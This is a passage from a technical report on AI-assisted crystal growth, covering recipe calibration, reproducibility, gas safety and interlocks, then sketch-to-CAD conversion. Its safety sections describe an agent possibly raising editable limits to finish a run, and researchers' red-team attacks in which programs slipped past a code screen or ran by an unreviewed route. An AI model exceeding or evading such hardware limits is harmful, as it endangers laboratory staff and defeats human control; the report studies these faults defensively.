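Whether or not a simulation is calibrated, its results still need to be checked against a real crystal. In *Optimizing the chemical vapor deposition process of 4H–SiC epitaxial layer growth*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested their optimised recipe in a reactor. They used CVD for epitaxy, which grows a thin layer that continues the crystal structure of the wafer underneath. They simulated 60 combinations of gas flow, pressure and temperature, at about two hours each, and trained a neural network on 50 of the results. The network's errors on the other ten were under 1%.

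An optimiser then chose a temperature of 1,887.2 K (about 1,614 °C), a pressure of 81.4 mbar and a total gas flow of 135.28 standard litres per minute. The table compares the calculated and experimental results for this recipe and for the reactor's standard one. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the growth rate across the wafer divided by its average, so a lower figure means a more even layer.

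| Recipe | Result | Calculated | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Growth rate (µm per hour) | 55.90 | 57.57 |
| Standard | Coefficient of variation | 5.89% | 4.24% |
| Optimised | Growth rate (µm per hour) | 69.53 | 72.45 |
| Optimised | Coefficient of variation | 2.04% | 2.05% |

The paper's abstract gives the errors for the optimised recipe as 4.03% for deposition rate and 0.49% for the coefficient of variation. Both figures come from a single growth run, and Tang and colleagues report no repeats.

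The 0.49% is much less impressive than it looks. It is the difference between 2.04% and 2.05%, divided by 2.05%. The team calculated the coefficient from growth rates measured at seven points on the wafer. If one of those points lay one standard deviation from the average, changing its measured growth rate by about 0.06% would shift the coefficient from 2.04% to 2.05%.

For the standard recipe, the simulation predicted evenness far less accurately. The paper gives the error as 1.65%, but that is the difference in percentage points between 5.89% and 4.24%. The relative error, which is how the 0.49% was calculated, is 39%. The paper doesn't explain why the method was 39% out at one setting and 0.5% out at another, so luck probably played a part. The simulation also held the whole chamber at one temperature, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic.

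The 4.03% error is more believable, but it also needs repeat runs. Strüber and colleagues measured growth rates of 143 ± 4 µm per hour (just under ±3%) in four PVT runs with nominally identical settings. PVT is a different process, so this is only a rough guide. If Tang's reactor varied as much around the one measured result, the error in another run could be anywhere from about 1% to 7%.

The optimised recipe does seem better than the standard one. The measured growth rate rose by 26% and the coefficient of variation halved, both large changes compared with that spread. But the researchers left the evenness of the dopants (added atoms that set electrical behaviour) and the distribution of defects to later work.

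### Moving to another furnace, or running the same one again

At the flow settings of the MoS2 run, narrowing the tube from 5 cm to 2.5 cm would speed up the gas in the hot zone from about 19 to 77 cm a minute, because the cross-section is a quarter as large. The vapour would then have much less time to react before it passes the wafer, so copying every temperature and flow correctly would not reproduce the same process in the narrower tube.

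Keeping the inner parts the same can reduce the differences between furnaces. Strüber and colleagues report growing 100 mm silicon carbide crystals in a water-cooled and an air-cooled furnace using the same arrangement of crucible and insulation, with no adaptation. This is encouraging, although their laboratory had developed the arrangement over about 15 years.

The arrangement inside a furnace can change from one production run to the next. *Data-driven inverse uncertainty quantification* (2025) uses production data from a commercial CVD reactor that coats cutting tools. The reactor holds a stack of 40 to 50 trays, and the manufacturer changes the shape of both the trays and the tools to suit each order. A simulation calibrated on one arrangement may therefore be wrong for the next, even in the same reactor.

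Run-to-run variation is expensive to measure because each run provides only one example of it, however many wafers the run contains. *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (2026) deals with this problem in making light-sensitive transistors, using data from about 14 process runs. A furnace load is typically 25 wafers, so 14 full loads would provide 350 wafers but only 14 examples of how loads differ. Software that treats the wafers as 350 independent results will greatly underestimate the uncertainty of its predictions for the next load.

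*Atomistic Insights into MOCVD Growth of GaAs* (2026) proposes reducing the number of experimental runs by using them to calibrate a simulation of the atoms reacting on the surface, rather than to train a surrogate from scratch. This makes sense, since the simulation already contains much of the chemistry. But the paper assumes that far fewer runs would be enough and does not measure the reduction.

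### What growth papers leave out

A language model that drafts a recipe learns about furnaces largely from the methods sections of papers. In July 2026, *Are we facing a reproducibility crises in materials synthesis?* measured how complete those sections are in papers on MoS2 grown by CVD. The reviewers, at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, began with 1,573 separate articles from 2012 to 2024. They screened the abstracts with a keyword program that they had checked against human judgements, and kept 574 articles. After removing those outside the review's scope, they assessed 475 in full.

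They scored each article against a weighted checklist of the details needed to repeat the growth, and 115 articles reached the pass mark of 75%. The table shows how often articles gave some of these details. Precursors are the starting materials, here mainly the molybdenum and sulphur powders, and boats are the small trays that hold them.

| Detail | All 475 articles | The 115 that passed |
|---|---|---|
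| Growth temperature | 80% | More than 94% |
| Gas flow rate | 68% | More than 94% |
| Precursor masses | About 50% | More than 94% |
| Tube dimensions | 27% | About 70% |
| Distance between precursor boats | 24% | About 70% |
| Precursor-to-substrate distance | 16% | 39% |
| Boat dimensions | 2% | 4% |

The missing details are largely those that differ between furnaces. Only about 76 of the 475 articles give the distance between the wafer and the precursor, and about ten give the size of the boat. A model can learn a typical growth temperature from hundreds of examples, but very few show how that temperature should change with the geometry.

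More papers of the same kind would not solve this, because without failed runs a model has little evidence of where a recipe stops working. The reviewers call for researchers to publish unsuccessful results as well.

A published temperature can also be the heater's setting rather than the temperature of the material. The review covers a second process, which makes gold nanoparticles in boiling water. Some of those papers gave the synthesis temperature as 200–500 °C, which was the hot plate's setting. At normal pressure the water would have stayed near 100 °C. A furnace controller's set point can likewise differ from the wafer's temperature if the wafer is several centimetres from the thermocouple (the temperature sensor).

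The review measured how fully articles reported their recipes and did not repeat any experiments. It does not show that the 360 articles below the pass mark describe bad recipes, or that the 115 above it describe recipes that work elsewhere. A laboratory may get the same result every week from a process it describes badly. The reviewers ask whether MoS2 growth is hard to reproduce because it has so many variables or because researchers leave so many of them out, and counting missing details cannot settle that question. Their search found only one publication that comprehensively assessed how reproducible the growth itself is.

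### Checking a recipe against the furnace's own records

The laboratory can supply much of what the literature lacks. Before asking an AI system for a recipe, the grower should give it:

- the tube's inner diameter, the size and position of each boat, and the distance and angle of the wafer;
- temperatures measured at the powders and the wafer, alongside the controller's set points and the date of the last sensor check;
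- the power, frequency and coil position, if the furnace uses induction heating;
- the age of the tube, crucible and insulation, and a record of replacements;
- the mass, supplier and batch of each precursor;
- results from past runs, including failures, each linked to the correct run and wafer;
- several repeats of one reference recipe.

The list includes the precursor batch because powder grains of a different size can conduct heat differently. Strüber and colleagues note that this changes the temperature gradient in a PVT furnace, which affects the growth rate and the crystal's shape. The repeats give the only direct estimate of run-to-run variation. Every measured constant should also be recorded with its date, as Penkov's mirrors showed.

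The reviewer should next check whether the recipe extrapolates beyond the conditions the laboratory has tried, comparing each setting separately with its past range, because an overall similarity score can miss a serious mismatch. Petkovic and colleagues measured how far Czochralski data for germanium and gallium arsenide were from the data for silicon. The overall statistical distances were almost equal, at 0.0115 and 0.0116, but the distances for pulling rate alone were 0.05 and 0.99. The silicon simulations covered pulling rates only up to 2 mm per minute, while those for gallium arsenide went up to 15 mm per minute.

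A recipe can also combine familiar settings in an unfamiliar way. A simple test measures its distance from the nearest past run:

d = minᵢ √( Σⱼ [(xⱼ − xᵢⱼ)/wⱼ]² )

Here xⱼ is the proposed value of setting j, xᵢⱼ is its value in past run i, and wⱼ is a change large enough to affect the film noticeably. Suppose a laboratory has run its molybdenum source at 520 °C with 50 sccm of gas, 540 °C with 75 sccm, and 560 °C with 100 sccm. A new recipe asks for 560 °C with 50 sccm. Both values are within the tested ranges, but if a change of 10 °C or 20 sccm noticeably affects the film, d is about 2.4, so the grower should treat the run as an experiment.

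Optimisers often return values at the edge of the permitted range, and these deserve extra suspicion. The best recipe from Tong and colleagues used a liquid 115 mm in radius, the largest value in their training data. The true optimum may be at a larger radius, where the surrogate has no data.

A Gaussian process's uncertainty estimate accounts only for the settings it is given, so replacing the crucible will not change the estimate unless someone enters the new crucible as an input. A grower using a language model can ask it to give a source for each value and mark the values it estimated. The grower then has to check those sources, because the model may cite a paper that does not contain the number.

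Growers should recalibrate after replacing or moving any part that affects heat or gas flow, after changing the precursor batch, and whenever the reference recipe gives a result outside its usual spread. If the measured temperature falls at constant power but the growth rate stays the same, they should check the pyrometer first. If the growth rate falls too, the furnace itself has probably changed.

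Some furnaces need this after every run. In the simulation by Strüber and colleagues, a 25% rise in the insulation's conductivity lowers the crucible temperature by about 26 °C, more than the usual error of 10–20 °C in their calculations. Their solution is to replace about a quarter of the insulation before each run, so that the furnace returns to nearly the same state. A laboratory that keeps using the old insulation has to update the simulation instead, then retrain the surrogate and search again, because the best recipe for new insulation may not be the best for old insulation.

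## Approving and testing a growth recipe

A recipe that suits the furnace on paper may still release a poisonous gas, or work once and never again. A careful laboratory orders its checks so that they catch dangerous faults first and expensive ones next:

1. Review the chemicals and their hazards.
2. Compare every setting with the equipment's limits.
3. Run a trial with less at stake.
4. Repeat the full run.
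5. Measure the films.
6. Build devices and test them.
7. Lock the settings and release the recipe.

If a recipe fails and someone changes it, the new version goes back to step 1, because a change that improves the film can also introduce a hazard.

### Reviewing the chemicals

The reviewer has to consider what the process produces as well as what goes in. The MoS2 run that starts from two powders also produces sulphur dioxide, a toxic gas. When 15 mg of molybdenum trioxide reacts fully, it produces about 4 cm³ of the gas, which the exhaust must carry away.

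Suppose a grower asks an AI system for a more even film, and it proposes gas sources instead of powders. *Cross-Modal Characterization of Thin Film MoS2 Using Generative Models* (2025) reports using such a process to grow single layers on two-inch sapphire wafers from hydrogen sulphide and molybdenum hexacarbonyl, after heating the wafer in hydrogen. Hydrogen sulphide is toxic and flammable, and the hexacarbonyl is toxic and can give off carbon monoxide as it breaks down. The film is still the same material, but the hazard review for the powder furnace no longer applies. The University of California, Irvine's *Toxic Gas Program* (2025) requires laboratories to update their written procedures whenever a process, a material or the equipment changes.

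Gas mixtures need their own check. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, classes a mixture as flammable if it contains more than 5.7% hydrogen in nitrogen, or more than 2.9% in argon. If a language model replaces the nitrogen with argon but keeps the hydrogen at 5%, the mixture becomes flammable, even if every flow stays within its controller's range. Adding hydrogen to the powder recipe would also put a fuel in the same tube as the oxygen, and Berkeley Lab requires a review of any operation that mixes the two. Because hydrocarbon oil should not meet an oxidising gas, its rules also cover the oil in the vacuum pump, which a recipe would rarely mention.

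Software can do some of this work. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a simulated laboratory that rejects dangerous reagent combinations and volumes too large for their containers before a robot acts. Such a program relies on the compatibility tables it is given, so a specialist still needs to check unfamiliar precursors.

### Keeping limits out of the AI's reach

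The second step checks the recipe against the limits of the furnace, pump and gas lines. Interlocks should enforce the most important of these limits. These are devices or low-level controls that block an action or shut equipment down when a safety condition fails. For example, an interlock might close the hydrogen valve when the exhaust fan stops, even if the recipe calls for hydrogen.

An instruction in the prompt to stay below 850 °C gives much weaker protection. The model may answer differently next time, or act on an old sensor reading, as Penkov's agent did when the plasma failed to light. An agent that can edit the limit might also raise it to finish a run. The people responsible for the equipment should therefore set the limits for temperature, pressure and gas flow somewhere the agent has no write access.

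Laboratory gas systems already work this way, and protected people from human mistakes long before AI agents existed. Georgia Tech (2022) defines a gas cabinet as a ventilated enclosure that shuts off the gas automatically after a leak or excess flow. Clemson University requires continuous monitoring of flammable gases, except for very small cylinders and cabinets that restrict the flow and stop it if the exhaust fails. Berkeley Lab requires gas to shut off automatically in a power cut if the controls that prevent a hazard have no backup power.

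The main guideline for chip-making machines is SEMI S2, which covers environmental, health and safety matters. SEMI lists a July 2024 revision as current. But compliance doesn't prove that an interlock is good. In June 2022, Nguyen's *Critical Revision to Safety Interlock Design Systems in SEMI S2* reported experts' concerns that the guideline's definitions were inadequate, that a compliant interlock system might fail to meet safety requirements, and that the maintenance rules were unclear. Nobody had publicly reported unsafe equipment as a result. The task force working on the problem wanted designers to consider accumulated faults, not just single failures.

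A softer kind of limit adjusts a command before it reaches the machine. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a design proposal for AI-run laboratories, places a safety layer between the AI planner and the hardware. The layer replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. For a furnace with a maximum temperature Tₘₐₓ, the rule could be

dT/dt ≤ γ(Tₘₐₓ − T)

Here dT/dt is the heating rate, T is the current temperature, and γ sets how quickly the furnace may approach its maximum temperature. With a maximum of 850 °C and γ = 0.1 per minute, the furnace may heat by up to 10 °C a minute at 750 °C, but only 1 °C a minute at 840 °C. If the AI's recipe specifies 20 °C a minute at 750 °C, the furnace heats at 10 °C a minute instead.

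The rule works only if the temperature reading is right, so the furnace still needs an independent cut-out with its own sensor. The filter also changes the recipe by slowing the heating, which can let sulphur reach the oxide powder too early, so the log should mark any run in which the filter acted.

### What AI-operated laboratories have shown

*Autonomous Quantum Transport Measurements of 2D Semiconductors by an AI Agent*, from September 2026, describes an agent that can access its instruments only through a frozen Python script. The script fixes the permitted gate voltages, sweep rates, magnetic fields and temperatures. The agent measured MoS2 devices in campaigns of up to six days, which shows that it can do useful work within such limits. But the main text reports no attempt to exceed them, so the campaigns provide little evidence about whether the limits would hold.

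*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller record from a chemistry laboratory in Toronto. An agent chose which samples to inject into an analytical instrument, within limits a researcher had approved. Software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls. One would have injected a sample before the researcher had enabled the agent. The others mostly involved duplicate requests or a busy instrument. The agent never submitted an unapproved method, so the campaign did not test the check meant to block one.

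About 20 minutes after the campaign was approved, the researcher wanted every sample measured, which meant raising the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change was made directly in the database, bypassing the approval step. Nobody used the emergency stop during the campaign. Liu and colleagues note that their checks control access to the instrument but do not assess chemical hazards.

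The strongest evidence comes from researchers who attacked their own system. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) let an agent write programs for a Duke University experiment on trapped ions, charged atoms held in place by electric fields. A simulator first runs each program, and a filter compares every hardware operation with the limits for the device it uses. If a device has no listed limits, the filter blocks the program and refers it to a person. The agent has no access to the oven that supplies the atoms, and the filter rejects any program that operates the oxygen valve.

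In the attacks, the numerical limits were reliable for operations the simulator could detect. However, some programs got past an earlier screen of the code, and programs could run without review through a separate route. The filter also keeps a record of programs it has approved, so after an operator tightens a limit, a program approved under the old limit can still run until the operator cancels its approval. A furnace controller that stores approved recipes could have the same fault.

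Penkov and colleagues kept their interlocks in the sputtering machine's control software, where the agent's access key could not override them. They did not attack the system, but their work revealed two faults that matter for any gas process. The configuration file swapped the labels of the argon and nitrogen valves, and the machine's emulator used the same file. A recipe could therefore pass in the emulator and still open the wrong valve on the real machine. One of the researchers found the mistake before the chamber runs. With hydrogen and argon, the same mistake could defeat a correct flow limit.

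The second fault appeared during the chamber runs, when an automatic pause left the valves open and the gas flowing because nobody had defined a safe state for the machine. This did little harm with the gases in use. In a furnace supplied with hydrogen sulphide, a pause has to shut off the supply, and the agent should not be able to resume the run on its own.

*PUDA* (2026), a software system for automated laboratories, takes a similar approach to Penkov's. Its agents can arrange approved commands into a procedure but cannot rewrite the code that controls a device. None of these systems can predict whether a permitted recipe will grow a good film. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, a program can stay within every limit and still run a meaningless experiment.

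### A first run with less at stake

Testing a recipe on an emulator first is cheapest, but it only shows that the recipe runs to the end. In Penkov's study, the emulated throttle valve opened fully at the end of a run, while the same command left the real valve nearly closed.

The next trial uses the real furnace with an inert gas and no reactive materials. The grower heats an empty wafer through the full programme and compares the temperature at the wafer with the set point. The grower also tests the interlocks, for example by lowering the alarm threshold to 400 °C and checking that the furnace shuts down when it reaches that temperature. The grower should also time how long the abort command takes. Penkov's machine took about 30 seconds to shut down. At 100 sccm, a furnace that kept its valve open for that long would release another 50 cm³ of gas.

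The first reactive run then uses a small wafer and just enough material to give a measurable film, with a trained person present throughout. UCI asks for a leak test before each experiment with toxic gas and recommends that nobody work with such gases alone. The small trial mainly shows whether the full run is safe to attempt. It does not reproduce every condition of the full run, since the smaller amount of powder runs out sooner.

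### How many successes are enough

Suppose a recipe succeeds with probability p on each run. The chance that n independent runs all succeed is pⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

pₗₒᵥᵥₑᵣ = 0.05^(1/n)

| Successful runs, no failures | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

Schmidgall's August paper reports only one success for each of its three materials, which is therefore compatible with a recipe that fails 19 times in 20. The bound is a cautious limit rather than a best estimate, so the true success rate may be much higher. One failure lowers the bound considerably. Nine successes in ten runs give a bound of 61%, and a laboratory with one failure needs 93 runs in total to reach a bound of 95%.

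The calculation assumes that the laboratory defined success beforehand and counted every run. If a grower drops a failed run because "the tube was dirty", the success rate no longer reflects how often the recipe works in a real laboratory. Penkov's team listed the runs it did not score, with reasons, so readers can judge the exclusions.

It also assumes that the runs are independent and have the same chance of success. Ten runs in one furnace in one week may share a batch of sulphur, a worn tube and a faulty thermocouple. The first two mirrors from Penkov's agent agreed to within 0.8%, which showed that the machine was consistent, but the same outdated deposition rate had made both too thick.

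In the extreme case, the sulphur batch alone decides whether a run works. Ten successes with one batch then count as a single success, and the bound drops from 74% to 5%. For cases in between, a rough guide is

nₑ = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where nₑ is the equivalent number of independent runs and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same group. If ρ is 0.5, ten runs are worth about 1.8, and the bound is about 19%. A laboratory that can afford only ten runs should spread them over several weeks and at least two batches of each precursor, and include a change of tube if the released recipe is meant to survive one.

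Recording measurements instead of pass or fail gets more information from each run. If film thickness is normally distributed from run to run, ten runs can support the same claim as 59 straight passes, provided their average lies at least 2.9 standard deviations inside the limit. This applies to a single upper or lower limit, and the runs still have to be independent.

### Measuring the film

An optical microscope shows how much of the wafer the film covers and the shapes of separate crystals. On a suitable wafer, colour and contrast also suggest the number of layers. A neat MoS2 triangle is often a single crystal, but once triangles merge into a continuous film, the boundaries between them may be invisible. The image also doesn't show missing sulphur atoms.

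| Property | Suitable measurements | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Thickness | Atomic force microscopy across an edge; X-ray reflectivity for stacks | Residue at the edge; a poor fit to the X-ray data |
| Crystal structure | X-ray or electron diffraction | A small sample that does not represent the wafer |
| Defects | Raman spectroscopy and light emission; electron microscopy for individual atoms | Strain, which can also shift the optical signals |
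| Uniformity | The same measurement at points chosen beforehand | Points only near the centre |
| Electrical performance | Transistors and Hall measurements across the wafer | Bad contacts on a good film |

Atomic force microscopy traces the surface with a fine tip. Raman spectroscopy shines a laser on the film and measures small shifts in the scattered light. In MoS2, the two main peaks are about 19 cm⁻¹ apart in a single layer and about 25 cm⁻¹ in a thick crystal. Strain and added charge also move the peaks, so a laboratory should confirm the layer count by a second method.

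The instrument also has to be accurate enough to enforce the limit. Penkov's team used an optical profiler for a quick check of total thickness and planned to reject any mirror more than 3% too thin. The profiler's readings were 8–9% lower than those from X-ray reflectivity, so the team relied on X-ray reflectivity instead.

A mirror can also have a fault that doesn't show in its average layer period. Before the AI experiments, the same laboratory made two mirrors from one human-written recipe, with average periods of 6.854 and 6.835 nm. The period varied by 1.1% through the first mirror but by 2.6% through the second, enough to split its X-ray peaks in two. The machine's log showed nothing unusual in pressure, gas flow or current.

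The measurements should cover everything the device needs. In *Human-AI collaborative autonomous synthesis with pulsed laser deposition for remote epitaxy* (2025), people and language models reviewed the results between automated batches while growing barium titanate on graphene. Raman measurements showed which conditions left the graphene intact, but those conditions did not produce the best barium titanate. The team needed a two-step process, first in argon and then in oxygen. An agent scored only on the state of the graphene would have stopped too early. Appearance is also weak evidence for an unfamiliar compound, so the layered MXene product still needs its atomic structure confirmed.

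### Testing devices

*Controlling Quantum Materials by Growth* (2026), a review of MoS2 and related materials, links variations in these films to changes in the number of charge carriers and how often they scatter. Both affect a transistor. A common measure of its performance is the field-effect mobility, which describes how easily carriers move through the film:

μ = [L / (W C V)] × (dI/dVg)

L and W are the length and width of the channel, C is the gate capacitance per unit area, V is the voltage along the channel, and dI/dVg is how strongly the current responds to the gate voltage. Poor metal contacts reduce the current and make the film look worse than it is. Building devices on a trusted reference film at the same time helps distinguish growth faults from contact faults.

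In one small example of what electrical tests can catch, the September measurement agent found no clear signal of the kind it needed on a second, low-quality MoS2 device. It tried two more sweeps, skipped the remaining steps and reported that it accepted none of the peaks. A recipe needs tests on many devices from several runs and different parts of the wafer, because the first good transistor may be on the best part of the film. It then needs tests after heating and long operation.

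### Locking and monitoring the recipe

The released recipe should specify the exact file, the furnace and its internal parts, the precursor grades, the acceptance limits, and who may restart a paused run. If an AI agent makes choices during growth, the release must also fix the model version and its instructions. Penkov's team changed models after the first chamber run and amended the instructions seven times, logging the reason for each amendment. These changes were sensible in a research project, but in production each would need a new assessment.

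A semiconductor plant has more to lose from a bad recipe than a laboratory does, but it has far more data. To qualify a changed recipe, engineers typically split a batch of wafers between the old recipe and the new one, then put both groups through the same later steps. They compare the groups' film measurements, contamination, electrical results and share of working chips. If the new recipe does well, they extend it to more wafers and then to other machines, testing each machine separately.

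Engineers then monitor production with control charts. They plot a measurement from each run against limits usually set three standard deviations above and below the normal average. In an invented example, a film has a target thickness of 50 nm, a permitted range of 48–52 nm and a standard deviation of 0.4 nm between runs, so the control limits are 48.8 and 51.2 nm. A film of 51.5 nm is still acceptable, but because it is outside the control limits, something in the process has probably changed.

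A stable process crosses such limits by chance about once in 370 runs. If the average drifts to 50.8 nm, the chart takes about six runs, on average, to show a point outside the limits, which is about 150 wafers in a furnace that holds 25. Plants therefore also check for several high or low results in a row.

An AI controller can make a stable process worse by correcting it too often. If it adjusts the growth time after every run to cancel the last error, it adds the previous run's noise to the next one, because much of that error is random. The standard deviation then rises by about 41%, from 0.4 to 0.57 nm. Penkov's agent was right to correct a 20% error that appeared in two mirrors, but the same response to a 0.5% error could have increased the variation.

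Change control covers everything that could affect the result, including a new gas supplier, a replacement tube and a software update. An engineer records the proposed change, decides which tests to repeat and gets approval before the change goes into production. Safety rules need similar control. At the Albany NanoTech semiconductor complex in New York, NY CREATES's *Procedure for Toxic Gas Monitoring System TGMS Requirements and Configuration* requires a named safety executive to approve any exception.

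A university laboratory rarely has enough furnace time or staff for all of this. At one run per working day, 59 runs take nearly 12 weeks, and another group may use the furnace for selenium between runs. A more realistic option is a limited release, such as permission to use the recipe in one furnace with one precursor batch after ten recorded successes. The laboratory can still keep a simple control chart by repeating a reference recipe every few weeks. Even with few runs, it needs full gas safeguards, because a leak can hurt someone on the first run.

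## Turning a sketch into a CAD model

An AI system can turn a sketch that gives no thickness into a complete CAD model by filling in a thickness itself, and the designer then has to notice the guess. By contrast, a furnace cannot run a growth recipe that has no temperature.

The designer of the L-shaped pump bracket wants a plate 4 mm thick with two 6 mm holes, 40 mm apart, but has made only a quick perspective sketch. It shows an L, two circles on the upright leg and the number 40 between them.

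### What the sketch leaves out

The sketch lacks most of what a workshop needs:

- Scale: the 40 has no unit, and it could run between the centres of the holes or between their edges. If it is the gap between the nearest edges, the centres of two 6 mm holes are 46 mm apart.
- Thickness: the designer drew each edge of the plate as a single line.
- Hole type: a circle could mean a plain hole for a bolt, a threaded hole or an accurate hole for a locating pin.
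- Material: steel, aluminium and plastic brackets all look the same in pencil.
- Tolerances: nothing shows how far the 40 may vary.
- Mating parts: the sketch does not include the pump's own hole pattern or show how the other leg attaches to the frame.
- Loads: the pump's weight, vibration and heat are all absent.

Software can use the one written dimension to estimate others by proportion. Suppose the circles are drawn 50 mm apart and 8 mm wide. If the 50 mm stands for 40 mm, the holes are 6.4 mm across. But drawing a circle 1 mm too narrow or too wide changes that estimate to 5.6 or 7.2 mm, and perspective adds more error because it shrinks whatever is further away.

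### Four conversion routes

Some systems treat the drawing as a series of modelling steps. The software records each stroke, groups related strokes and matches each group to a CAD command. For the bracket, the L-shaped outline becomes a profile, the lines running back from it become an extrusion, and each circle becomes a cut. In *Sketch2CAD* (2020), the user draws one change at a time and the software interprets it in the context of the existing shape, which reduces the ambiguity. Free2CAD, a later system described in Qi's *From XR Sketches to CAD* (2026), maps groups of strokes in a freehand drawing to a sequence of commands. *CADrawer* (2026) works from 3D sketches and also uses construction lines, the guide lines that designers draw to position things. It also considers how the strokes relate in time, which a photograph of a paper sketch does not record.

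A vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, can turn a user's sketch and any notes into a program that builds the part. The model writes code for a CAD library such as CadQuery, which uses Python, and running the code produces the solid. If the program stores the distance between two holes, 40, as a named value, a designer can change it in one place. If it only places the holes at −20 and +20, someone has to work out that the two numbers belong together.

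In *VisCAD*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained such a model to write code for FreeCAD, an open-source CAD program. The model accepts text, engineering drawings, photographs and rendered images. The team trained it first on nearly a million CAD programs, then on about 150,000 product images, and finally on about 10,000 carefully selected examples. It averaged 0.5540 out of 1 on the team's benchmarks, barely ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.5496. Letting the model write 16 versions and choose the best raised its score to 0.5797, but asking it to revise its program step by step did not improve the score.

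The score combines the share of programs that run, two measures of overlap with the correct shape, and a rating from another AI model. Before measuring the overlap, the software rescales the generated part to match the correct one. A bracket made twice the intended size, with holes 80 mm apart instead of 40 mm, would therefore lose no marks for overlap. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results on drawings do not measure accuracy in millimetres.

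*Parametric CAD Bench v3* (2026) tests newer models on engineering drawings. Its 13 combinations of model and agent software scored between 8.18% and 84.66%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, 22 points above Opus 5 in the same agent software. Scores also depend on the software. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 31.10% with one agent program and 17.45% with another. Because the drawings include dimensions, a high score shows that an agent can follow a drawing, but not that it can infer what a rough sketch omits.

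An agent can also operate the CAD program as a person would. To train VideoCAD, the MIT team started with records of design commands such as "line" and "extrude". Chu explains that these were too general, so the team translated each one into mouse and keyboard actions. To draw a line, for example, the agent selects the line tool, clicks on one pixel, then moves to another and clicks again. The agent also had to learn which region to select and when to zoom in. In *From Sketch to CAD Code*, Man reports that the recorded sequences are up to 20 times longer than those in earlier datasets for software-operating agents. Long sequences are harder because an early mistake can ruin every later step. On the bracket, a click a few pixels off could select the inside of a circle instead of the plate around it, and the agent would extrude a peg where the hole should be.

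Mehdi Ataei of Autodesk Research, who did not work on VideoCAD, called it "an early foundation" and hoped for successors that handle assemblies, constraints and messier human workflows. Constraints are rules that the CAD program maintains, such as keeping two holes the same size. *CAD-Assistant* (2025) sends commands to FreeCAD through its Python interface instead of using mouse clicks, and has a separate tool for converting hand-drawn images into geometry.

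The remaining route generates a mesh from an image. Edwards, Man and Ahmed, in *Sketch2Prototype*, used it to make prototypes from sketches of objects such as phone stands and mugs:

1. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, describes the sketch in words.
2. DALL-E 3, an image generator, produces four pictures from the description.
3. Three other models turn a chosen picture into 3D meshes, and a person picks the best one.
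4. The person repairs the mesh and exports it as an STL file for printing.

The team deliberately left out any words written on the sketches, and chose pictures without text because text spoiled the meshes. A number written on a sketch, such as the bracket's 40, could therefore be lost at the start. The same description gave different pictures each time, and a request for a small change often altered the whole design. Many meshes had holes, rough surfaces or loose fragments. Edwards and colleagues intended the results only as prototypes that look like the product. Newer models probably make cleaner meshes, but even a clean mesh has no named dimensions.

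| Route | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Strokes to commands | Editable steps, and sometimes a link from each stroke to its feature | Shapes that need commands the system does not know |
| Model writes code | An editable program and exact faces, suitable for a STEP file | The link between the sketch and each value |
| Agent operates CAD software | The program's own file, with its build history | Usually the history, when someone exports the part to another CAD program |
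| Image to mesh | The general appearance, in a printable form | Build steps, named dimensions and true cylinders |

A user who does not know which route a tool takes can ask it to change the hole spacing from 40 mm to 45 mm. In a well-built parametric model, the holes move and everything else stays the same.

### Why a plausible completion can be wrong

A model trained on existing parts tends to fill in a missing dimension with a common value. If most small brackets in its training data are 3 mm thick, it will probably use 3 mm, and the result will look right because it resembles other brackets. But bending stiffness rises with the cube of the thickness, so if the designer wants a 4 mm plate, the 3 mm plate will be only 42% as stiff.

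A completed model can also have the right shape but change incorrectly when someone edits it. Suppose the upright leg is 60 mm wide. One CAD model places each hole 10 mm from its nearest side, while another places each hole 20 mm from the centre line. Both put the holes 40 mm apart. If someone widens the leg to 70 mm, the holes in the first model move to 50 mm apart and no longer fit the pump. *Lost in Translation* (2026), from Autodesk Research, notes that designers can build the same geometry in many ways, so the finished model does not reveal what they intended.

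Qi proposes sorting the features of a sketch into errors and intentions. Errors include noise, such as a shaky line, and misjudgments, such as drawing one chair leg too short. Intentions include features the designer chose and parts the designer deliberately left open. The table applies these categories to the bracket.

| In the sketch | Possible reading | Response in CAD |
|---|---|---|
| One edge wobbles | Noise | Straighten it and record the correction |
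| One circle is slightly larger | Misjudgment | Add a constraint that keeps the holes equal |
| Both top corners have the same curve | Intended feature | Keep the curve but let the designer change its radius |
| The inside corner is only a faint line | Open part | Offer alternatives, such as a sharp or a rounded corner |

These readings are only possibilities. The larger circle might be deliberate if one hole takes a bolt and the other a locating pin. The faint corner might be a detail the designer has already decided on but not bothered to draw. As Qi notes, a small deviation can be intentional and a large one can be a mistake, so geometry alone cannot show which it is.

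An irregularity may be more likely to be intentional if the designer repeats it, and the speed, pauses and corrections in a drawing may help to distinguish an open choice from an unfinished one. Qi presents these as hypotheses for future experiments. The whole framework is an unvalidated proposal, and it concerns sketches that people draw in 3D with virtual or augmented reality headsets. Its categories give a reviewer useful questions to ask about a paper sketch, but no evidence yet shows that software can answer them reliably.

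Qi also suggests that the system should decide whether to act, ask or wait according to its uncertainty and the harm that a mistake could do. A simple version of this rule is to ask when

pC > q

where p is the chance that the guess is wrong, C is the cost of the mistake and q is the cost of asking. If there is a 10% chance that the holes should differ, and remaking the bracket would cost £40, the expected loss is £4. A question that takes the designer ten seconds is cheaper.

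### Results on real hand-drawn sketches

Zhang, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Rethinking Human Intent-to-CAD*, measured how much accuracy a system loses when people draw the sketches instead of software. Their system, HiCAD, writes CadQuery code from a sketch, a written description or both. They trained it on about 82,000 existing CAD models, each paired with a synthetic sketch. Software made each sketch by projecting the model's visible edges onto a page and adding small random shifts to imitate a human hand.

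After this training, the researchers rewarded the system for producing the right shape:

r = 0.2/(1 + G) + 0.8 × IoU

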